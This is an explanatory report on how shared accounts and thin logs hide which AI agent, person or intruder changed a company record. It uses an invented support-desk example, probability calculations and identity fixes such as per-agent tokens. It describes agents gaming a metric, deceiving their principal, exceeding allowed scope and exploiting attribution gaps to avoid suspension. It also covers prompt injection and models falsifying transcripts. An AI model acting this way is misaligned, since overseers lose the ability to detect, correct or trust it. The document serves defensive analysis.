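# Attribution gaps as cover for a misaligned AI agent in company systems

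## AI agents, accounts and logs inside a company

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act in computer systems as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to deal with customers, edit records, approve payments and write software. When something harmful happens in a system where agents work alongside employees and ordinary programs, investigators have to establish which actor did it, on whose instruction, and why. Security teams call this attribution. An attribution gap exists when the evidence fits two or more answers equally well. Such a gap can leave investigators unable to tell whether the agent pursued aims nobody gave it or the harm had a more familiar cause, such as a software bug or a break-in.

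AI agents differ from chatbots mostly in their autonomy. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines agents as systems that create content but also carry out complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes their working cycle. The agent takes in instructions, fetches further context based on them, processes the results, possibly takes some action, and returns a response. It can fetch context several times before the job ends.

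Some vocabulary from ordinary computer administration is needed to follow what such a system records. An account is a named identity within a system, with a set of permissions. A credential is the secret, such as a password or digital key, that a person or program presents in order to use an account. Employees normally have an account each. Software uses a service account, and several programs often share one. A log is the running record that a system keeps of events, usually with a time and an account for each. With agents, two roles matter as well: the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the operator is the organisation that runs it. (Identity engineers also use "principal" for the agent's own verified identity, which can confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures.)

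### One request, from the employee to the database

In an invented example, Ana works in customer support at a company that services boilers. She notices that a customer, Mr Okafor, has written from a new email address, and she asks the company's AI support agent to update his record from his latest message. Commercial products already do this sort of work. *Allow the customer agent to access and update CRM data*, a help page for HubSpot's customer-management software, describes settings that let a company give an agent access to up to ten fields of its contact records and choose how the agent checks a customer's email address before sharing anything.

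Ana has signed in with her own account, so the sign-in log records her name and the time. The support software may also keep the words she typed. Ana is the principal and her employer is the operator.

The agent's software then builds a prompt, the text the language model will read, from the company's standing instructions, Ana's request and a list of available tools. If an outside firm hosts the model, the software sends the prompt with a key that belongs to the company, and the host's log may hold nothing about Ana. Whether the company keeps its own copy depends on its settings. Salesforce's *Agentforce Implementation Guide* (2025) tells administrators to turn on Audit and Feedback if they want to store prompts and responses. A separate switch starts session tracing, which captures every turn of a session but uses up more of the customer's paid credits, so a company that leaves it off to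 save money would have no trace to examine after an incident.

The model can act on the customer database only by producing tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a tool and the values to pass to it. Here it first produces a call requesting Mr Okafor's latest message. The software runs the call and adds the message to the prompt, which now contains text from outside the company as well as Ana's own words. The model reads the whole prompt and produces a call to the update tool with the customer number, the name of the field and the new address. A good tool-call log keeps both calls in full, while a less detailed one shows only that the agent used the update tool at 14:02.

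To run that last call, the software needs an account in the database, and companies arrange this in different ways. Microsoft's *The agent's user account in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes an agent that performs tasks on behalf of a user, one that runs as an autonomous application, and one that has its own user account, as a "digital worker". At Salesforce, an agent that employees use inside Salesforce runs in the context of the logged-in user, while a customer service agent runs as a dedicated "agent user" with its own profile and role. Ana's company has given the software one service account, svc-support, for every request from every employee. Salesforce rules out a sign-in method for outside agents on its Headless 360 product because, as at Ana's company, all calls would run as one identity and the audit trail for individual users would be lost.

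The database changes the field and adds a line to its history: 14:02, svc-support, customer 4471, email, old value, new value. The agent replies to Ana that the record is up to date.

### Which actor, on whose instruction, and why

Three weeks later Mr Okafor complains that he never received a safety notice about his boiler. He has never seen the email address on his record. An investigator opens the database history and finds the line from 14:02.

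If only the support agent uses svc-support, and the tool-call log contains a matching call at the same minute, the investigator knows that the agent made the change, but not who or what prompted it. The entry doesn't mention Ana, all her colleagues use the same agent through the same account, and a scheduled job could also have triggered the agent. Even if the investigator finds Ana's request to use the address in the latest message, the history doesn't explain why a different address is now on file.

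Writers on agent governance often divide these questions further. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing multi-agent systems, asks who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool it used, under whose authority and against which constraints. Most of these subdivide actor and instruction. *SARC* also usefully warns that an agent acting for a user is not the user, and that the record must distinguish them. If Ana's company had let the agent use her account and logged nothing more, the history would show Ana's name at 14:02, and she would have to explain a change she didn't make.

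Even identifying the actor can take extra work. Microsoft tells customers of Entra Agent ID, its identity system for agents, that audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other kinds by default. Operations that start from an agent's user account "appear as users". To tell whether an entry came from an agent, an administrator has to look up the account's identifier in another system or match the entry against the sign-in logs. This works only if the company still has both sets of records.

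Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a case close to Ana's. An office agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Responsibility in such a system runs along a chain from the user to the agent, then to a skill (an add-on ability, often from a third party), a tool and a service. If one agent hands a task to a second, which then calls an outside service, the log may show the second agent's call but not the agent that started the task. A log can also show that a database query took place but omit its contents and results, so nobody can reconstruct the event. Or it can show the query and the email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft and that a person approved the second attempt. Nian and colleagues point out that without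 those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that evaded the policy. The missing steps are also directly relevant to why the agent acted as it did.

Some products partly close the attribution gap. Glean, which sells AI agents for office work, gives everyone who runs a particular agent the same credentials, but its audit log names the user or schedule that started each run, which is a simple form of delegation record. Most companies seem to lack such a link in at least some of their systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This is only one survey, and its respondents may not be typical.

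Recording the reason for an action is harder than recording its sponsor. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent systems, includes an audit trail that links each action to the request that triggered it and keeps the agent's chain of reasoning. But the model under investigation wrote that reasoning, so an investigator can use it as evidence but can't assume it is true. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry, among other questions, how agents could log their intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, but they did not propose an answer.

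### What governments call accountability risks

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. "Agentic AI" covers both single agents and systems made of several. In its announcement, CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, listed "accountability gaps" among the new risks, along with privilege escalation and emergent behaviours. In the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute the problem to the architecture of these systems, which can obscure what caused a particular action.

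Delegation is part of the difficulty, because an agent may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents, sometimes without the operator seeing it. The same prompt can also lead to different actions on different runs, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context changes. An investigator who re-entered Ana's request might well get the correct address. Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make the logs very big, and much of the content is repetitive or loosely structured. Tools may also run outside the part of the system that the operator monitors.

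The agencies illustrate this with a group of agents that makes an error while approving payments or updating records. Planning, retrieval and execution agents each made part of the decision, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The equivalent in Ana's company would be one agent that interprets her request, another that finds the message and a third that writes the address, perhaps each with its own log. The agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and keeping unified logs of everything that passes between agents. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is cautious given that agents already edit customer records and write code.

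The scenario is hypothetical and concerns an honest error. The guidance covers stolen keys and deceptive agents under other headings, but an investigator with a single ambiguous log entry has to consider all three possibilities at once.

### Four explanations for one log entry

Mr Okafor's record may be wrong because of a mistake or fault that nobody intended. The model may have copied an address from an older message in the same thread, or a bug in the update tool may have written another customer's address to his record. The agencies note that language models "quite often make mistakes" and invent plausible details to fill gaps in their knowledge.

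A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Someone could have sent the company a message in Mr Okafor's name that included a line addressed to the agent, and the agent could have acted on that line as though it came from Ana. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden target is the agent that monitors the inbox. It classes a hijacked agent's actions as instructed, separate from actions an agent takes on its own.

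An outsider who stole the key to svc-support could also have changed the record directly, without involving the agent. GAO warns that a stolen credential lets an attacker act under a false identity, and the agencies add that theft becomes possible when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them across several agents or protect them badly. The entry in the database history would look the same as it does now. The tool-call log would have no matching call, but that would be evidence that the agent didn't make the change only if the company kept the log and had reason to trust it. Tamper-evident logs are designed to provide that trust by making later edits visible.

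The remaining explanation is that the agent acted on aims of its own. A misaligned agent pursues aims that its principal did not give it and would reject. Suppose the company scores its support agent on the number of open complaints, and the agent diverted the email of a customer who complains often to keep that number down. Neither Ana nor her employer asked for that. If the agent also told Ana that Mr Okafor had requested the new address, so that she would not find out what it was doing, it would be scheming, which means behaving in a misaligned way and deliberately hiding its aims from the people in charge. The agencies treat such conduct as a practical concern. They write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown.

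It is sometimes unclear whether an agent's behaviour is a fault or reflects its own aims. The agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart. The agent follows the literal instruction but defeats its purpose. Some investigators would classify that as a badly written goal, others as misalignment. The case of a dishonest employee who orders the agent to make a harmful change is simpler, because the agent did what its principal told it to do and the instruction came from a person.

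The 14:02 log entry is the same under all four explanations, but the company's next step depends on which one is right. Engineers repair the tool or the prompt if there was a fault, screen what the agent reads if it was hijacked, and replace the key if it was stolen. If the agent acted on aims of its own, the company has to take it out of service and review everything else it did under svc-support.

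## Why an unclear record can protect a misaligned agent

An investigator who cannot separate the four explanations for the 14:02 entry will probably settle on the commonest, a fault. If the agent in fact acted on aims of its own, the company then repairs a tool that was working and leaves the agent in place. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some AI agents may have aims that their principals would reject, and may do harm in pursuing them.
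2. Many of the harmful things such an agent could do look like faults or break-ins afterwards.
3. Investigators start from whichever explanation is commonest.
4. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well gives them no reason to move from that starting point.
5. So they put the harm down to a fault or a break-in, and the agent keeps its access.

The fourth step is arithmetic. The other steps are claims about models, incidents and companies, and they may be true at one company but not another.

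### Aims, appearances and first guesses

The premise about aims is fairly modest, and evaluators have seen behaviour that supports it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models into high-stakes simulations, in which agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case with real-world effects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

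A hacking exercise with the safeguards switched off is very different from editing customer records, and the rate of bad behaviour depends heavily on the model and the task. After four similar incidents in its own testing, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also uses "misalignment" more broadly than this report does, to include reckless pursuit of an assigned task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents.

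A case from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, supports the next two premises. Researchers affiliated with the company were training an agent called ROME when security alerts showed traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, they first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as a misconfigured firewall rule or a compromise from outside. They changed their minds when the violations kept recurring and the firewall's timestamps matched periods when the agent was calling tools and running code. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the mining arose "without any explicit instruction".

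An investigator who finds a genuine fault has a good reason to stop looking, even when the fault is only part of the explanation. During hacking exercises, Claude models broke into real companies' systems after prompts told them they had no internet access and a misconfiguration left the connection open. Everyone knew from the start that the models had done this, so only their reasons were unclear. In July 2026, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it decided that the models had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. The operational failure was still real, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented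 the incidents.

It is sound practice to start with the more common explanation, as doctors and mechanics do, but no one knows how often this leads investigators to miss a misaligned agent. These two cases became public because someone kept looking. Otherwise, both would presumably have been recorded as faults or break-ins.

### How far ambiguous evidence moves a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds:

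posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agent is misaligned, divided by the probability of seeing it if something else caused the harm.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a misaligned agent causes 1% of incidents like Mr Okafor's, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. In 10,000 such incidents, a misaligned agent caused 100 and something else caused 9,900. Suppose also that a certain piece of evidence turns up in half of the 100 incidents that a misaligned agent caused.

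| Likelihood ratio | Misaligned-agent incidents with the evidence | Other incidents with the evidence | Probability of a misaligned agent, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely either way) | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |
| 10 | 50 | 495 | about 9% |
| 200 | 50 | about 25 | about 67% |

The line in the database history belongs in the top row. It leaves the investigator's estimate at 1%, and so would a hundred more lines like it, because each multiplies the odds by one. If the investigator discovered that the agent's wrong addresses belonged mostly to customers who complain a lot, that evidence would belong in the middle row, and the odds would still be about ten to one against a misaligned agent. Evidence for the bottom row would probably have to be a complete and trustworthy record of the run, showing that the update tool worked, Mr Okafor's message was harmless, and the model noted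 his complaints before choosing a different address.

Ruling out one of the other explanations can leave the probability of misalignment almost unchanged. Suppose the probabilities are 1% for a misaligned agent, 80% for a fault, 10% for a stolen key and 9% for a hijacked agent. A matching call in a reliable tool-call log rules out a stolen key. The investigator then knows that the agent acted, but hardly any more about why. The probability of a misaligned agent rises from 1% to 1 in 90, or about 1.1%, and the probability of a fault rises to about 89%.

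Missing evidence also helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. If Ana's company never switched on session tracing, the lack of a trace is equally likely under every explanation, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. If tracing normally runs but has a gap at 14:02, the gap may be useful evidence, because a bug in the update tool would not usually cause one and somebody with something to hide might.

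### From a low probability to continued access

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a company can restrict an agent without believing it is misaligned. On a simple cost calculation, suspending the agent makes sense when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the agent is misaligned, *L* is the further loss it would cause if it stayed, and *C* is the cost of suspending it. With invented figures again, let suspension cost £5,000 and the further loss be £100,000. At 1% the expected loss is £1,000 and the agent stays. At 9% it is £9,000 and the agent should go. Under these figures an unclear record really does protect the agent, because clearer evidence would have changed the decision.

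If the possible loss were £1 million, the protection would disappear, because even a 1% chance of that loss gives an expected loss of £10,000, twice the cost of suspension. An agent therefore gains most from an attribution gap when the harm looks minor and the business would struggle without the agent. Cheaper measures than suspension weaken the protection further. Ana's company could stop the agent editing contact details for a week, or have an employee approve each change. But this assumes that somebody does the calculation, and in many support departments a colleague is more likely to correct the address and close the ticket.

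### Whether the agent has to know about the gap

An attribution gap can exist even when every agent in the company is behaving well. An accidental copying error made under svc-support is as hard to trace as a deliberate change, so the investigator loses time even though no agent benefits.

Suppose next that the agent diverted Mr Okafor's email to keep the number of open complaints down, and its planning did not involve accounts or logs. The shared account still makes the change hard to trace, so the agent stays in service and benefits from the gap without intending to. Something similar may have happened with Mythos 5. Its repeated statements that it was in a simulation contributed to the milder first reading of its conduct, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. The company can't be sure the statements were sincere, because its analysis of the model's internal activity weakly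 suggested that some of the statements did not match that activity.

An agent could also exploit a gap knowingly, by acting where it expects investigators to blame a bug or an intruder. Only this case requires scheming, because the agent needs some idea of what the logs record and who reads them, and it must prefer that those readers reach the wrong answer. To show that an agent had this preference, investigators need methods for finding its motive, which go well beyond reading a database history.

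A misaligned agent that pays no attention to logs can still escape blame if the logs are poor enough, so evidence that models rarely scheme would not fully solve the problem. Scheming would make it worse, because a scheming agent would tend to act where the evidence is thinnest. Misaligned agents would then be overrepresented in the cases that tell investigators the least.

### What risk reports and tests suggest about scheming

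Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to act very reliably and evade detection over a long period. That reassurance may not apply as well to a company like Ana's, where a single change is ambiguous from the moment the agent makes it, so the agent doesn't need to keep evading detection.

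Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, but did find limited misalignment that appeared only in some contexts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, examines abilities a model would use to hide misconduct, including opaque reasoning and secret keeping. As of August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still judged models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight, but listed as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. However, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. When it released Claude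 Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents were disclosed.

In November 2026 Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, though he described such marginal judgements as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model is less likely to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

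Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes such results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much that awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the low rating is too optimistic. Some evidence of concealment also comes from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where agents tried to falsify their own transcripts.

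The investigator cannot use any of these ratings as a prior, because they concern catastrophic harm and Mr Okafor missed a safety notice. A model that deserves a "low" rating for catastrophe could cause almost none of a company's unexplained record changes, or 1%, or 5%.

### Objections and replies

Repeated misconduct can expose an agent, though this doesn't help with a single serious act. An agent that diverts one complainer's email will probably divert others, and weak evidence adds up. If each incident is only twice as likely under misalignment as under the alternatives, seven of them raise a 1% prior to about 56%. But this calculation is valid only if the incidents are independent of one another under each explanation, and a bug in the update tool would also recur. ROME's trainers did catch on because the alerts kept coming, although the matching timestamps were probably stronger evidence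 than the repetition. Somebody also has to connect the incidents, which is hard when one team has filed its case as a software bug and another as phishing.

Agents also leave far more records than people do. An agent's software can store every prompt, every tool call and much of the model's written reasoning, while a dishonest employee's reasoning leaves no transcript. Those records let Anthropic revise its account of the incidents, but searching them was not easy. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, then learned that the scan had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. A new monitor that Anthropic later tried out, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had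 described the setting as simulated. The objection has real force where an operator keeps full records and has the means to search them, but Ana's company may have neither the records nor the means.

Most incidents really are faults. With a 1% prior that a misaligned agent caused an unclear incident, an investigator who always attributes such incidents to faults will be right 99 times in 100, which few diagnostic rules can beat, but will miss every case caused by a misaligned agent and leave that agent running. If a company files every unclear incident as a fault, its statistics for the year will show no misaligned agents, whatever actually happened, and next year's investigators will start from an even lower prior. Filing these incidents as "cause undetermined" takes no extra work and avoids biasing the prior.

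Suspecting the agent too readily lets human intruders escape, which is the objection that should worry a security team most. In the invented breakdown above, stolen keys are ten times as common as misaligned agents. If the cause was a stolen key, a company that switches off its agent and closes the case leaves the thief with a working key. A dishonest employee could also use the agent as a scapegoat. These are good reasons not to blame the agent by default, but they don't support any other default. While the evidence fits both a stolen key and a misaligned agent, the company can replace the key and restrict the agent on the same afternoon, and leave open who was responsible.

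### The operator's own interest in the answer

The people who investigate usually work for the operator, and some explanations suit the operator much better than others. A fault can be fixed and the matter closed. A break-in makes the company a victim, though perhaps a careless one. If the agent is misaligned, the company has to do without a system it relies on, and possibly explain why to customers and regulators. A company that also sells the agent has even more to lose. When the agent comes from a supplier, the operator can have the opposite incentive. Ana's employer might prefer to blame the supplier's model than admit that it had left one key unchanged for two years.

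It is hard to say how much these incentives distort findings. Anthropic attributed its mild first account to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. It then published a harsher account and also raised its own risk rating, both against its commercial interest.

Outside review is the usual remedy, but its value depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the four hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to broader terms that let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who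 may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. A wrong email address at a boiler company will get no such review, and the administrator who set up svc-support may well be the person who decides that it was a bug.

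## Shared accounts and borrowed credentials

An account name in a log identifies an actor only if one actor uses the account. NIST considers credential sharing a breach of a core tenet of identity management, because accountability depends on verifying which person or service is attempting a transaction. Companies that deploy agents often share credentials anyway, usually because that is the quickest way to get an agent working.

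### An agent signed in as an employee

Suppose Ana's company had let the support agent work through her own login. She connects the agent to the customer database once, by signing in and approving the connection. The database issues a token, a piece of data that a program can present in place of a password, and the token carries her name. The agent's software stores it and presents it whenever the agent edits a record. The database finds the token valid and records each change as Ana's:

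```
13:58  ana  customer 4471  phone    changed
14:02  ana  customer 4471  email    changed
14:09  ana  customer 2093  address  changed
```

Ana typed in the phone number herself, and the agent changed the email address. The investigator can't tell which of them made either change, or who made the one at 14:09. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, published by Auth0, which sells sign-in software, describes the same effect, in which the log makes it look as if "user X did Y" when an agent did it. Ana could even blame the agent for a change she made herself, and the investigator couldn't use this log to disprove it.

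Auth0 mentions, as a complication, that the person and the agent may work from different devices and network addresses. If the database logs the address behind each request, an investigator can use that difference to separate Ana's changes from the agent's. This won't work if the agent runs on her laptop.

### Several agents behind one account

A service account at least keeps Ana's name off changes she didn't make. But suppose the company later adds a billing agent, which chases unpaid invoices, and a clean-up agent, which merges duplicate records. The svc-support account already has the right permissions, so an administrator copies its key into the settings of both new agents. The database checks only that the key is correct:

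```
14:02:07  svc-support  customer 4471  email   changed
14:02:09  svc-support  customer 4471  status  changed
14:02:09  svc-support  customer 8816  email   changed
```

Any of the three agents could have made any of these changes. The investigator can't tell whether the two changes to Mr Okafor's record belong to the same job, whether an employee asked for either, or whether someone outside the company has a copy of the key. The investigator might be able to find out from the agents' tool-call logs, if the company kept all three logs and their clocks agree to within about a second.

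Sharing an account also hides patterns in what each agent does. If the support agent diverts the email of customers who complain, its odd changes are mixed in with hundreds of ordinary ones that the other two agents made under the same name. The company also can't cancel the key without stopping all three agents. That raises the cost of suspension, *C* in the earlier calculation, and makes it more likely that a suspect agent stays in service.

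### A request that drops out along the way

Giving every agent its own account doesn't help much if the agents pass work to one another without passing on who asked for it. Suppose an intake agent reads employees' requests, a search agent finds the relevant messages and a records agent edits the database. Ana's colleague Ben sends a request one second after hers:

```
intake agent   14:01:50  request from ana
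intake agent   14:01:51  request from ben
records agent  14:02:04  request from search-agent: set email, customer 4471
database       14:02:07  records-agent  customer 4471  email  changed
```

The records agent's log accurately shows that the search agent sent it the request. But the investigator can't tell whether the request began with Ana, Ben or neither of them. The investigator also can't check whether the task changed along the way, because nothing connects the final instruction to what an employee typed.

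Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe a path from A to B to C to D in which each handover can be valid, but no standard method passes on a record of the whole path. Agents are especially prone to this problem because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, the user who requests a task, the actor that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different.

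### What the 2026 surveys found

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% reported that their agents act through shared or generic service accounts, and 31% reported that agents act under a human user's identity. Better arrangements were also common, with 52% using an application or workload identity and 36% giving the agent its own identity. The figures total more than 100% because many organisations use several methods.

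In the full report, 68% of organisations could not distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly", a group that includes companies that can usually tell the difference. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), left out the "very". The 68% alone makes the problem look worse than respondents described it, because 69% in the same survey agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. Both results can be true, since a company may be able to reconstruct an action with some effort but not recognise it at a glance.

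The claim that 28% of organisations can trace agent actions to a human sponsor also needs correcting. It comes from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran in September and October 2025, with 285 responses. The Alliance reported that 28% could reliably trace actions "to a human or system" across all environments, but Strata (2026), the survey's sponsor, changed this to a "human sponsor". Tracing an action to a scheduled job would satisfy the Alliance's wording but not Strata's, so the share of organisations that can always find a responsible person is probably below 28%. However, *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) adds that 46% could trace actions in some environments, while only 9% couldn't do it at all and 16% were unsure.

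Both sponsors sell products that address the problem. Aembit, which paid for the January survey, sells access management for agents, and Strata sells software that coordinates identities across systems. Each helped write its questionnaire, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. Both were online surveys of people who chose to respond. It is hard to say which way that biases the results. If the samples had been random, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for the 68% and 5 for the 28%.

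Some respondents also had little experience with agents. In the January survey, 18% said they used none. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 40% of organisations in the Strata survey had agents in production.

Respondents may also misjudge their own systems. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents* describes another Alliance survey, in which 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents and 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. At least half must therefore have reported high confidence and also discovered unknown agents. A better test would be to give security teams a real log and have them pick out the agents' actions. The surveys are good evidence that shared and borrowed identities are common, but I would not rely on any of the percentages to within ten points.

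### A separate identity for each agent and run

The obvious fix is to stop sharing accounts and credentials. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. People at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

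*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a related draft from Anthropic, also forbids reassigning an agent's identifier. If the company had retired the support agent and given its name to a replacement, the 14:02 entry would point an investigator reading the log three weeks later to the wrong agent. The investigator also needs a record of what each identifier referred to at the time, and only 21% of organisations in the Strata survey kept a real-time register.

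Giving the agent its own identity still doesn't separate Ana's job from Ben's. Auth0 recommends separating them with a run ID, a label that every system copies into its log. If the intake agent had labelled Ana's request r-5512 and the other agents had passed the label on, the investigator could have matched it to the database change in seconds. But a plain label is reliable only if the programs copying it are. A separate credential for each run would be stronger but awkward to implement. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) explains that OAuth, a widely used system for granting programs access, requires programs to register in advance, while agents start on demand and may exist only briefly. A practical compromise is to give the agent a lasting identity and include a run ID in each credential it receives.

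Companies can already give software its own identity using SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIFFE names each workload, meaning a piece of software deployed in a particular configuration for a single purpose. The support agent's name might be `spiffe://boilers.example/support-agent`. When the agent's software starts, it requests its identity from a local service. The service checks the running program and its surroundings against the company's rules, so the software doesn't need a password. The service then supplies a private key and a signed certificate containing the name. The software uses the key to prove its identity to the database, which checks the certificate against the company's root keys. The key and certificate expire soon afterwards, and the software fetches new ones automatically.

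Under this arrangement, the administrator has no permanent key to copy into the billing agent's settings. But many running copies of a program can share one SPIFFE name, so the company still needs run IDs. SPIFFE also relies on the operator isolating workloads well enough that one can't steal another's credentials. The name identifies the software around the language model, so the company has to record separately which model was in use at 14:02.

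### Credentials that expire with the task

Short-lived credentials shrink the list of suspects. If the key to svc-support has not changed for two years, anyone who obtained a copy in that time, including a former administrator or someone who stole it from a supplier, could have edited Mr Okafor's record. If the credential lasts one minute, the investigator only has to consider who could have obtained and used it within that minute.

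A company can also tie a credential to a particular task. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which carry a unique transaction number and details such as the amount of a payment. Nobody can change those details or reuse a token for a different transaction. A token for Ana's request could specify customer 4471, the email field and the new address, so the investigator would know that the token could not have authorised a change to customer 8816.

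Many companies don't yet do this. In Baron's survey, 20% replaced agents' credentials continuously or after each use, 9% rarely or never replaced them, and 33% didn't know how often they were replaced. In the Strata survey, 44% used or planned to use static API keys, which are fixed secrets that work for anyone who has a copy. Kasselman and colleagues call them an "antipattern" for agent identity.

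### Tokens that name the principal and the agent

OAuth lets a person give one program limited access to another without handing over a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade the tokens it holds for a new one, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates Ana looks the same as her to the database, as in the log where every change carried her name. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

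For Ana's request, delegation would work like this:

1. Ana signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies her.
2. The software contacts the company's authorization server, which issues tokens. It submits Ana's token as the `subject_token` and the agent's own token as the `actor_token`.
3. The server validates both. If Ana's token has a `may_act` field, which identifies who may act for her, the server can check that the agent matches.
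4. The server issues a new token for the database, with Ana in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field.
5. The database checks the token and copies both names into its history.

The standard doesn't cover the last step, so the company has to configure the database to do it. Leaving out some technical fields, the new token would contain:

```
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
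  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "edit-contact-details",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

If all three agents used such tokens, the earlier svc-support log would become a set of delegation records:

```
time      sub            act            run     customer  field
14:02:07  ana            support-agent  r-5512  4471      email
14:02:09  ben            billing-agent  r-5513  4471      status
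14:02:09  cleanup-agent  -              r-5514  8816      email
```

The clean-up agent ran on a schedule and acted for no particular employee, so it is the subject and there is no separate actor. The company added the run ID, which RFC 8693 does not define. An investigator can now see that the support agent changed Mr Okafor's email address using Ana's authority, and can go straight to the prompts and tool calls for run r-5512.

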